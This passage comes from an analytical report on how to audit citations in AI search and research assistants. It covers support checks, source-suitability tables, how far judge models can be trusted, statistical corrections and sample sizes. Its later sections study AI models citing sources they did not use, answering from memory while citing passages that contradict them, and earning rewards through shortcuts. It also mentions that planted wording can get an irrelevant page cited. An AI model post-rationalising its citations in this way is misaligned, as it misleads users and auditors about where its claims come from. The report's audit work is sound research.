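- The check fails a citation if the page contradicts the claim, omits it, or leaves the judge model uncertain. A cautious judge therefore lowers the score, and the paper does not report the three outcomes separately.
- For the topic check, the judge model received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper does not give a limit for the support check. If the same limit applied, a claim from page 20 of a report would fail however well the report supported it.
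- A link at the end of a passage counts as the source for every earlier sentence in the passage without a link of its own. A writer who meant it only for the last sentence gets several failures.
- The paper describes a test on 130 questions, but some of its figures do not fit that number. It reports that 83.3% of one model's attempts produced a cited report. With 130 questions, the nearest possible values are 83.1% and 83.8%, whereas 25 out of 30 gives exactly 83.3%. Each model may have answered far fewer questions than the headline suggests.
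- The paper gives no sample size at all for the tool-call test. GPT-5.4 also scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls, which is well above its scores at 70 calls or more in the table.

The gap between working links and supported claims is too wide for these problems to explain entirely, and the decline for GPT-5.4 is steep. But if the law set a threshold of, say, 60%, which models passed would depend largely on the testers' choices.

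If a citation came with a quotation, the tester could go straight to the passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models to follow every claim with a document number and a verbatim extract. The models were much better at finding the document than the passage. On biomedical questions, one of them scored 58 out of 100 for choosing the right documents and 6 for quoting the right text. Some of the quotations were only a few words off, and software that replaced each quotation with the closest real passage raised the quotation score to 24 on biomedical questions and from 13 to 62 on general factual questions.

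The researchers also discarded about 850 questions from two datasets whose documents gave useful background but no sentence that directly supported an answer. A rule requiring quotations would be hard to apply to such sources, which human authors often cite. The rule would suit a drug dose or a point of law better than a general explanation.

### Whether the source suits the question

A page can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. In one case from Seo and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 warned of dizziness and bruising in response to a question about exercising after giving blood. The warning matched its source almost word for word, but that source was a fitness app's blog.

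To measure this, the researchers built a dataset called CITETRACE. In March and April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies. They then fetched the cited pages and removed unusable cases, which left 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its source. One judge model, GPT-4o mini, classified all the pairs.

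The researchers grade support on five levels. The judge found that the source supported the claim in 61.2% of citations. The answer exaggerated the source in 7.1%, contradicted it in 1.1% and took the claim out of context in 6.1%. In the remaining 24.5%, the claim was not in the source at all. The researchers report that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", but that figure combines only the last two groups, and most of it is claims missing from the source, which is a different failing from distortion. They count exaggerated and contradicted claims as passes because a reader who opens the page will at least find the subject of the claim there. If only full support counts as a pass, 38.8% of citations fail.

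Suitability comes from a scoring table. The judge model sorts each source into one of ten subjects and six types, and the table gives a score from 1 to 5 for the combination. A score of 1 or 2 is a failure. Six of the ten rows are:

| Subject of the source | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
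| Legal | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums score highest for code because programmers test each other's answers there. By this table, 27.1% of citations rest on an unsuitable kind of source. A second table scores how well a page's purpose fits what the user wants. A sales page gets 1 for a factual question, and an opinion piece gets 5 when the user asks for opinions. Only 5.1% of citations fail this test.

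The suitability table scores a source by its subject and type, not by the question it is cited to answer. A recipe blog cited in an answer about drug interactions would probably fall under everyday life, score 4 and pass. No source can fail in the rows for everyday life, shopping and social matters, because the lowest score there is 3. The paper reports a failure rate of 38.3% for medical, legal and financial sources and 21.1% for the rest, and warns that risks are greatest where the stakes are high. Part of that difference arises because the table sets a higher bar for medicine, law and finance. The higher bar is reasonable, but it means the comparison does not show that models choose worse sources in medicine than in cookery.

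### Good sources, poor support

The models that chose the most suitable sources tended to represent them least accurately. GPT-5's sources failed to support the claim in 42.3% of citations and were unsuitable for the question in 8.0%, compared with 12.3% and 30.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku took 12.8% and 31.8%. A regulator that tested only support would therefore rank Claude Haiku above GPT-5, and testing only the kind of source would reverse that ranking.

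Seo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the companies' search systems. Models from the same company had similar scores, and differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in support and 96% of the variation in suitability. But a company's models share more than a search system, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of searching from those of writing.

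The companies also return citations in different formats, which may have exaggerated the trade-off. For OpenAI's models, the researchers scored the two sentences before each citation marker, which can include text the citation wasn't meant to cover. For Anthropic's, they scored the "cited_text" field, which in the fitness example is identical to the source. If that field generally holds an extract from the source instead of a sentence from the answer, the check compared the source with itself, and Anthropic's low failure rate means little. But the pattern does not depend on Anthropic alone. Among the other eight models, Perplexity's reasoning model had the lowest failure rate on support (18.0%) but failed on suitability 31.5% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini had the highest failure rate on support (44.9%) but failed on suitability only 14.3% of the time.

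The missing pages also mean that 27.1% could be too high or too low. The researchers could fetch only 58.3% of the unique web addresses, and those pages account for 63.2% of the citations. Forums and blogs often blocked the software, which excluded many unsuitable sources, so the paper calls its failure rates conservative. But a quarter of the failed addresses led to PDFs and office documents, which official bodies and journals often publish, and leaving those out makes the cited sources look worse than they were.

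The paper also gives two figures for how many users meet a misleading citation, "up to 90%" and "up to 96%". The higher figure matches the detailed results for only one model, a reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and it counts answers rather than users. Of that model's answers, 96.1% had at least one citation that failed on support, suitability or purpose. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share, 71.3%. Nobody measured how many people read those answers or whether the failures misled them.

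Any system looks worse when failures are counted by answer rather than by citation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, of which 13.1% failed on support. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, 1 − 0.869^12.7, or 83%, of answers would have at least one failure. The actual share was 62.9%, because failures cluster in some answers and the number of citations varies. According to Seo and colleagues, a 2025 medical audit by Kevin Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications* found that up to 90% of medical responses lacked full support from their sources. That figure also counts whole responses, so it includes any response with even one unsupported sentence. A rule that counted failed answers would also reward systems for citing less, so a drafter who wants thorough sourcing should count citations or statements.

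Whether a citation suits a question depends on more than the kind of source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked AI products slanted debate questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Depending on the product, between 49% and 95% of answers gave only one side, except in one YouChat mode, which always gave both. A one-sided answer can cite respectable sources and represent each of them accurately, yet still mislead by leaving out the opposing evidence. Neither a support check nor a table of source types would detect this omission.

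### Who may decide that a source is suitable

Two testers who disagree about whether a page supports a claim can settle it by reading the page together, but their judgment of whether the source suits the question depends on whom they trust. Seo and colleagues wrote their table themselves, drawing on a librarians' checklist and Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results. They then asked ten people per subject to score the same combinations independently. The average ratings never differed from the table by two points or more, and typically differed by about a third of a point.

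This is good evidence that the table reflects ordinary professional opinion, but it does not show that the type of publisher is a fair guide to an individual page. The table gives a drug company's website a failing score of 2 for medical content, even though the manufacturer's site is an obvious place to find the official leaflet for ibuprofen. The same leaflet on a regulator's website would score 5. The paper's definition of research also excludes preprints, so a paper might become suitable on the day a journal accepts it, even if its text is unchanged.

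A government that adopted such a table would create a larger problem, because official bodies score 4 or 5 in every row and the state would be requiring AI systems to prefer its own publications. That preference makes sense for the text of a statute, but much less sense for judging whether an agency handled an epidemic well, when the critics publish on blogs. The table has no row for politics, although one of the 28 communities discusses only politics.

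Letting the developer choose which sources are acceptable avoids official favouritism, but the choice is then made within a search system that outsiders cannot inspect. The developer may also favour publishers it does business with. Professional bodies are better placed to choose in fields where practitioners already agree on what counts as evidence. A medical college could reasonably list acceptable sources for a chatbot that doctors use to look up doses. Nobody has the same standing to draw up a list for a general chatbot that answers questions about cooking, tax and elections.

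For a general chatbot, a duty to show each source's publisher and the type of publisher is easier to defend. The patient could then see that advice on lisinopril came from a fitness app, and decide whether that is good enough. Even this requires classifying the sources, and automatic labels make mistakes. Seo and colleagues' judge model agreed with the human majority on the type of source 83% of the time, on a test sample that included extra examples of rare types. At that rate, about one label in six would be wrong, and some company blogs would be labelled as official bodies.

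## How far to trust the judge that scores citations

In the audit by Seo and colleagues, as in most recent citation audits, a model decided whether the sources supported the claims. The results of these audits are reliable only to the extent that the model's verdicts match those of a careful person.

### Three kinds of checker

The checkers that need the least computing power measure how much a claim overlaps with the cited passage. They count shared words, or convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measure how close the lists are. Overlap is a weak guide to support, because a passage that contradicts a claim uses much the same words as one that confirms it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same word overlap between scientific claims and passages that refuted them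 (0.055) as between claims and passages that supported them (0.064).

Entailment models, like the one in the ALCE benchmark, are small models trained on labelled pairs of texts to decide whether one text follows from the other. A prompted judge model is a general model, such as Claude or GPT, that receives the claim, the page and written instructions, and returns a verdict. It can apply whatever definition of support the instructions contain, but it costs far more to run and may give a different verdict on the same claim and page when run again.

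To validate any of these, researchers have people label a sample of claims and sources, run the checker on the same sample, and compare. They usually report one of two statistics. AUROC is the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e),

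where *p*o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes.

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether a checker that does well on one set of human labels also does well on another. They ran eight checkers, a mix of overlap measures and trained models, on four datasets, and tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge on a smaller sample. The table gives the AUROC of five of the nine checkers.

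| Dataset | Average length of evidence | Shared words | BERTScore (similar meaning) | General entailment model | MiniCheck (trained to check claims) | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 words | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA | 321 words | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

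The general entailment model was the best of the eight automatic checkers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where a similarity measure did best. Longer evidence may be part of the reason, since the model has to combine facts from about 14 sentences in LFQA but only four in AttributedQA. But when Ding and colleagues compared evidence of similar length, the model still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and only 0.60 on ExpertQA.

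The checker with the best average record may not be the best one for a new dataset. When the researchers picked the top checker on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored an average of 0.17 lower than the best available checker. Claude Opus 4.8 never dropped to chance, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items.

### Judges that pass different numbers of citations

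AUROC measures only how well a checker ranks claims. A pass rate also depends on the checker's threshold for passing a claim, which differs between judge models.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested judge models on the scoring method from PwC's audit of research reports. They generated a report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims. For example, one claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a textbook that defines it as infinite. Eight models then judged, for each of 624 citations, whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

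OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%. These rates must combine relevance and support, because GPT-5.4-mini's other published scores rule out 49.2% for either question alone. According to the reference labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant and 18.4% supported their claims, which averages 48.9%. GPT-5.4-mini came close to this average because it was too strict about relevance and too lenient about support, and the errors nearly cancelled out.

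The paper's error rates also imply that, on support alone, GPT-5.4-mini passed about 26% of the citations and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, passed about 12%. Yet the two have almost the same kappa against the reference labels, 0.58 and 0.59, because kappa does not distinguish wrongly accepting a citation from wrongly rejecting one. A regulator comparing them by kappa would see almost no difference, but would record more than twice as many passes with GPT-5.4-mini as with GPT-OSS-120B.

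The reference labels came from six models and one human reviewer. The models disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, and the reviewer ruled on those. Only 115 of the disputed decisions were about factual support, and on these each model matched the reviewer between 43% and 67% of the time. Rates this close to chance are expected, because at least one model was wrong in every disputed case. The six models agreed on the other 509 support decisions, and the reviewer confirmed them. Across all 624 support decisions, each model therefore matched the reviewer about 89% to 94% of the time.

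That is more reassuring for someone estimating an average than for a tribunal, since companies will mostly contest the doubtful cases. There was also only one reviewer, who could see the models' verdicts and may have been reluctant to overrule six verdicts that agreed.

When the judges assessed whether a citation supported its claim, most of their errors were rejections of good citations. They caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type of error, but wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Paying more did not help much. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped on support.

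### Why other studies find good agreement

Several studies report much better agreement between the judge and humans. Li and colleagues compared their judge with a legal expert on 837 judgments and found a kappa of about 0.82. Seo and colleagues report 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three annotators. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, reports a kappa of 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with another.

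The clinical task was easier because each claim came with a short verbatim quotation, so there was no need to search a long page for the relevant sentence. In the legal study, 364 of the 837 judgments were about whether a law or case exists, and for laws the system looked this up in a database. The expert who supplied the labels also led the work on the scoring rules. On whether reports described laws faithfully, the judge agreed with this expert with a kappa of 0.84, while a second, less involved expert did so with a kappa of 0.73. The judge had evidently learned to apply the first expert's rules, but another lawyer might well reject some of its verdicts. Li and colleagues describe the result as agreement with their protocol and do not claim that the verdicts are legally correct.

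Agreement also depends on how clearly the system writes. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised this to 75%. The judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of the disagreements. The judges in PwC's test erred mostly towards strictness, so an auditor cannot assume that all judge models err in the same direction.

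A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which annotator it is compared with. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with two annotators and found that the judges agreed less with one annotator, between 80% and 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the instruction on overstated claims more strictly.

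Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad citations in the sample. Goo and colleagues ran two checkers on 300 citations from AI literature reviews. The checkers agreed on 92.3% of them, but each accepted more than 93% of the citations, so they would have agreed on about 90% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.26. Researchers often balance validation samples to include plenty of bad citations, which tends to raise kappa. A high kappa on such a sample does not mean two checkers will flag the same citations in live answers.

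Judge models can agree with each other more than they agree with people, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human labels. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 items. The models had a kappa of 0.83 with each other and about 0.47 with the human labels. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, where judge models and law students graded legal reasoning rather than citations.

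### Anchoring the score to human labels

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They conclude that such a figure means nothing unless the checker is named, and that human labels should be used to decide how far to trust each checker.

The first step is to measure a checker's *sensitivity*, the share of supported citations it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of unsupported ones it rejects. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, a small model called AttrScore had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54. An entailment model had 0.25 and 0.97, and GPT-4o was in between, with 0.46 and 0.92.

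The auditor then sets a threshold that catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. To do this, the auditor collects citations that people have labelled unsupported, has the checker score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 200 of these citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 181st score (201 × 0.9, rounded up). The system flags every new citation that scores at or below it. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, this method catches at least 90% of them on average, regardless of how good the checker is, but a bad checker will also flag many good citations.

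How many bad citations the judge catches depends heavily on how closely the examples used to set its threshold resemble the errors it has to catch. A threshold set on easy examples, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper and had little to do with the claim, caught 90% of similar examples but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic and contradicted the claim. A threshold set on the hard examples caught 90% of them but also flagged about 46% of all citations in live answers.

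They therefore advise labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system under test. Labelling only flagged citations is a mistake, because it leaves out the unsupported ones that the checker scored highly, which are the hardest to catch. A random sample would include them, but if 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 4,000 to find 200.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

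A regulator who wants the overall support rate can keep an imperfect judge and correct for its errors. The judge's pass rate is the supported citations it rightly accepts plus the unsupported ones it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

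Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to judge models.

Suppose the law requires that sources support at least 50% of citations, and that a system's true rate is 57.1%.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
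|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Observed support rate | 60% | 45% |
| Result without correction | Pass | Fail |
| Corrected rate | 0.40 / 0.70 = 57.1% | 0.40 / 0.70 = 57.1% |

Without the correction, whether the company has broken the law depends on which judge is used. The lenient judge also overstates any true rate below 66.7% and understates any above it, so its errors help the worst systems most.

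The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the system under test as on the labelled sample. Goo and colleagues' entailment model accepted 25% of the supported claims in the labelled sample and 3% of the unsupported ones, so at those rates it could pass at most 25% of any system's citations. On 300 citations from live answers, it passed 82%. Entering that in the formula gives a true support rate of 361%, which is impossible, so the error rates from the labelled sample did not apply to the live answers. Perhaps the live answers stayed closer to the wording of their sources.

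*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that looks plausible, which makes it harder to notice than an impossible one. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 4.8 percentage points more biology questions right than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the same error rates could not correct both scores. These were exam questions, but a regulator comparing two companies' citations could make the same mistake. The regulator needs labelled citations from each company and should publish the judge's error rates for each.

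### How many citations to check

To estimate a support rate of about 60% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 1,024 independent citations.

Citations in the same answer are not independent, because one poor search can spoil several of them. The usual adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of citations per answer and *r* is the correlation between their verdicts. With 12 citations per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, and the auditor needs about 2,150 citations from 180 answers. A small pilot can estimate the correlation. Alternatively, the auditor can calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to compare 65,704 pairs of review comments, resampled the 82 papers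 the comments came from. It also redrew the judge's error rates each time, so the margin included the uncertainty about the judge.

That uncertainty can be larger than the sampling error. Say the auditor scores 1,024 independent citations with the lenient judge, and estimates the judge's error rates from 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations labelled by people. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 8 points around the corrected rate. The true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 65%, so the auditor cannot be confident that the system meets the 50% requirement. Scoring a million more citations would reduce the margin only to about 7 points, because the remaining error comes from the human labels.

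Reaching a margin of error of 3 points with this judge would take about 512 human-labelled citations of each kind, or about 1,024 in all, even with unlimited machine scoring. Labelling a random sample without the judge would take about 1,045, so the judge saves almost no human work. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would need only about 255 labels in all. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between chatbot answers and found none accurate enough to beat human labelling alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Judge models are more useful for repeated monitoring, where one set of labels can serve many rounds as long as the system and its users' questions do not change much.

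### What to settle before testing starts

A rule that sets a support rate should specify the judge before anyone sees a result. It should give the model's name and version, the instructions, the pass mark and how much of the page the judge receives, because all of these affect the score. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting off passages at a fixed length makes the unsupported rate several times higher. The rule also needs to specify how to treat citations for which the judge returns no verdict. If the judge's developer withdraws that version, the regulator can run a replacement on the existing human labels and measure its error rates again.

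The labelled reference set should be a random sample of citations from the system under test. At least two people should label each citation without seeing the judge's verdict, using a written definition of support and a procedure for settling disagreements. The regulator should keep the set confidential. Developers should not be able to use the judge's score to select their answers, which Gao and colleagues did in their test.

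For sampling, the rule has to specify who chooses the questions, how many answers to draw and how to treat pages the auditor cannot open. It must also specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its margin of error has to reach the required rate. In the example above, the estimate of 57.1% meets a 50% requirement, but the lower end of 49% does not.

A company should be able to have a person review any verdict against it, but such appeals can distort the overall score. Out of 1,000 citations with a true support rate of 57.1%, the lenient judge wrongly rejects about 57 and wrongly accepts about 86. The company will appeal only the 57 wrong rejections. If it wins every appeal, its score rises from 60% to 65.7%, even further from the true rate. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the citations the judge accepted, and use the results of the appeals and the sample to recalculate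 the rate.

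## Checking that the model used the source it cites

A citation is post-rationalised if the model did not use the cited page to produce its claim. When the page happens to support the claim, even a perfect check for support will pass the citation. To catch it, a tester has to change what the model reads and run it again, or examine the model's internals.

### Who loses when the model did not use the source

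If a model cites a leaflet it didn't use, a patient who checks the leaflet loses nothing, but publishers may lose the visitors and credit that citations bring. A rule based on which sources made a "significant contribution" to an answer, wording that the UK regulator dropped, would depend entirely on which sources the model used.

When two pages support the same fact, which one a model cites depends on how they are written. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web to answer everyday questions and picked 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same required fact. They froze the search results, rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had the model write its final answer again. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, although changing the layout without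 the wording had no stable effect. A publisher paid per citation would therefore earn more for presenting the same facts in a different form.

Users who trust a citation without opening it may also be harmed. If the leaflet and the model's memory agree, the patient has more reason to believe the claim, even if the model didn't use the leaflet to write it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore go too far in *Cited but Unused* when they argue that a page which did not produce a claim has no power to confirm it. The harm arises when the model picks a source because it matches what the model remembers. Suppose nine of ten retrieved pages give current advice and one gives advice that a regulator withdrew last year. A model that writes from the pages will probably give the current advice. A model that remembers the old advice can repeat it and cite the one page that agrees, and the citation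 will pass every check that the page exists and supports the claim.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for this in December 2024 and ran it on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
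2. The tester takes a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pastes it at the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

Pasting two words onto a passage about another subject does not make it evidence. If the model cites that passage, the researchers infer that the model already had its answer and cited the passage because its words matched.

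Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. The 57% is how often the model cited the altered passage under the most effective of the three edits, though the abstract presents it as an upper figure for citations that lack faithfulness. The researchers also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that inserting irrelevant text does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

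### A control without planting

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, and added a comparison that the original lacked. They ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with planting − share citing it without planting.

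In one of their cases, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among its five passages.

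The table shows how often this happened on four sets of questions, and the results when the researchers planted words in a passage the answer already cited for another sentence.

| Questions | Uncited passage: citation moved to it | Already cited passage: cited with planting | Already cited passage: cited without planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 78.9% | 100% |
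| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 89.6% | 100% |

The rates of 79–90% come from how Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage and counted citations, though without the last column they would look like widespread post-rationalisation. They picked a passage that the answer already cited and counted a citation to it anywhere in the new answer, so the rate without planting had to be 100%. Planting made the model cite the passage less often. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues describe using this stricter count, so their 55% may not have the same flaw.

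For uncited passages, the control rate has to be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original text exactly and the researchers set the model to always give the same output for the same input. A more informative control would paste in four unrelated words, to separate the effect of copied wording from the effect of any small change. The study's closest variant swaps in a passage from a different question. Without planted words, the four models in the study cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases, but models are unlikely to cite an off-topic passage anyway.

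### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, but their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that copying wording into a passage can lead the model to cite it. In the original run, the model cited the Ledger article, which supports the claim, and nothing in the test suggests that the model had ignored it. In the altered run, the cartoon summary contained the words "Heath Ledger plays the", and the instructions told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan accept that citing the summary could count as following the instructions, but they did not check by hand how often that explanation fits.

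The test can also miss citations that the model did not use. A model could answer from memory, cite the passage that best matches its answer, and keep citing it after someone plants words in another passage. The 14% could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of unused citations. The result also suggests that a website owner who can guess the wording of an answer might get an irrelevant page cited by pasting that wording into it. It is unknown whether this would work on the much larger models behind today's chatbots.

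### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent answers many questions, software compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model.

None of the three models did clearly better than the base model. The attributable rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on the web pages, where 5.9% of its citations moved compared with 2.9% for the base model. That difference was not significant under two alternative ways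 of running the test.

The design could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more. On two of the datasets the base rate was about 14%, so training could have cut it by a third without the researchers noticing. They also switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. That makes the comparison fair, but training might affect citations differently when an agent chooses its own sources.

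The result probably occurs because the reward ignores citations, so an agent isn't penalized for attaching the wrong one. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) points out that an agent can also earn full reward by taking a shortcut or by hallucinating an answer that happens to be right.

Some developers now reward citations directly, but mostly for whether the source supports the claim, not whether the model used it. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards an agent when its citations lead to real retrieved text and a judge model finds that the text supports the claim. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards citations that together contain every step needed to reach the answer, and deducts for irrelevant ones to discourage the agent from citing everything. Under either scheme, a citation that the model added after settling on its answer would earn the full reward if it supported the claim. *Beyond Correctness*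 (2025) comes closer to rewarding use of the source because it rewards reasoning that is faithful to the retrieved information, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. A model could learn to avoid that penalty by ignoring copied phrases at the end of a passage, and still answer from memory.

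### Changing the fact

Abbas and colleagues take a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false number, and on memory if it repeats the original. For example, when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false year. But when they dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still gave the true starting date of 1037 and cited two of those passages.

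Among claims with a clear outcome, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Within the Qwen family, the share rose with model size, reaching 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version. In the four largest models tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

This is better evidence of whether a model used its source than a moved citation, but the rates depend heavily on how the passage is edited. Qwen2.5-7B drew 4.6% of claims from memory when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller edits give the fairer figure. An early version of the test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage with a false date could still be titled "2016 Summer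 Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Larger models may also detect the test. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the planted number but added a comment that the source seemed wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models, small models that check whether a passage supports a claim, could not distinguish claims made from memory from claims drawn from the passages. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then citing a page that agrees with it. That explanation holds for ordinary answers but not for this result, because the edited passages contradicted the claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim. A competent support check would have rejected all 35, so the entailment models must have missed the mismatched numbers.

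The experiment also shows that the word "used" is ambiguous. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passage. Before the edit, the passage gave the same number the model remembered. In those 191 cases, the model might have written the same sentence if the passage had been missing, but it would have written a different number if the passage had given one. A rule that requires a model to use its sources has to specify whether the test is to remove the source or to change it.

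### Removing the source

The other way to test use is to delete a passage and have the model answer again. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that does this for each passage in turn, which takes 11 runs for an answer with ten passages. They left this step out of their main test of 7,405 questions because it required too much computation, so their evidence for it comes from a worked example. A small Qwen model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the two right articles. The removal test rated one of these articles as having little influence and seven uncited passages as influential.

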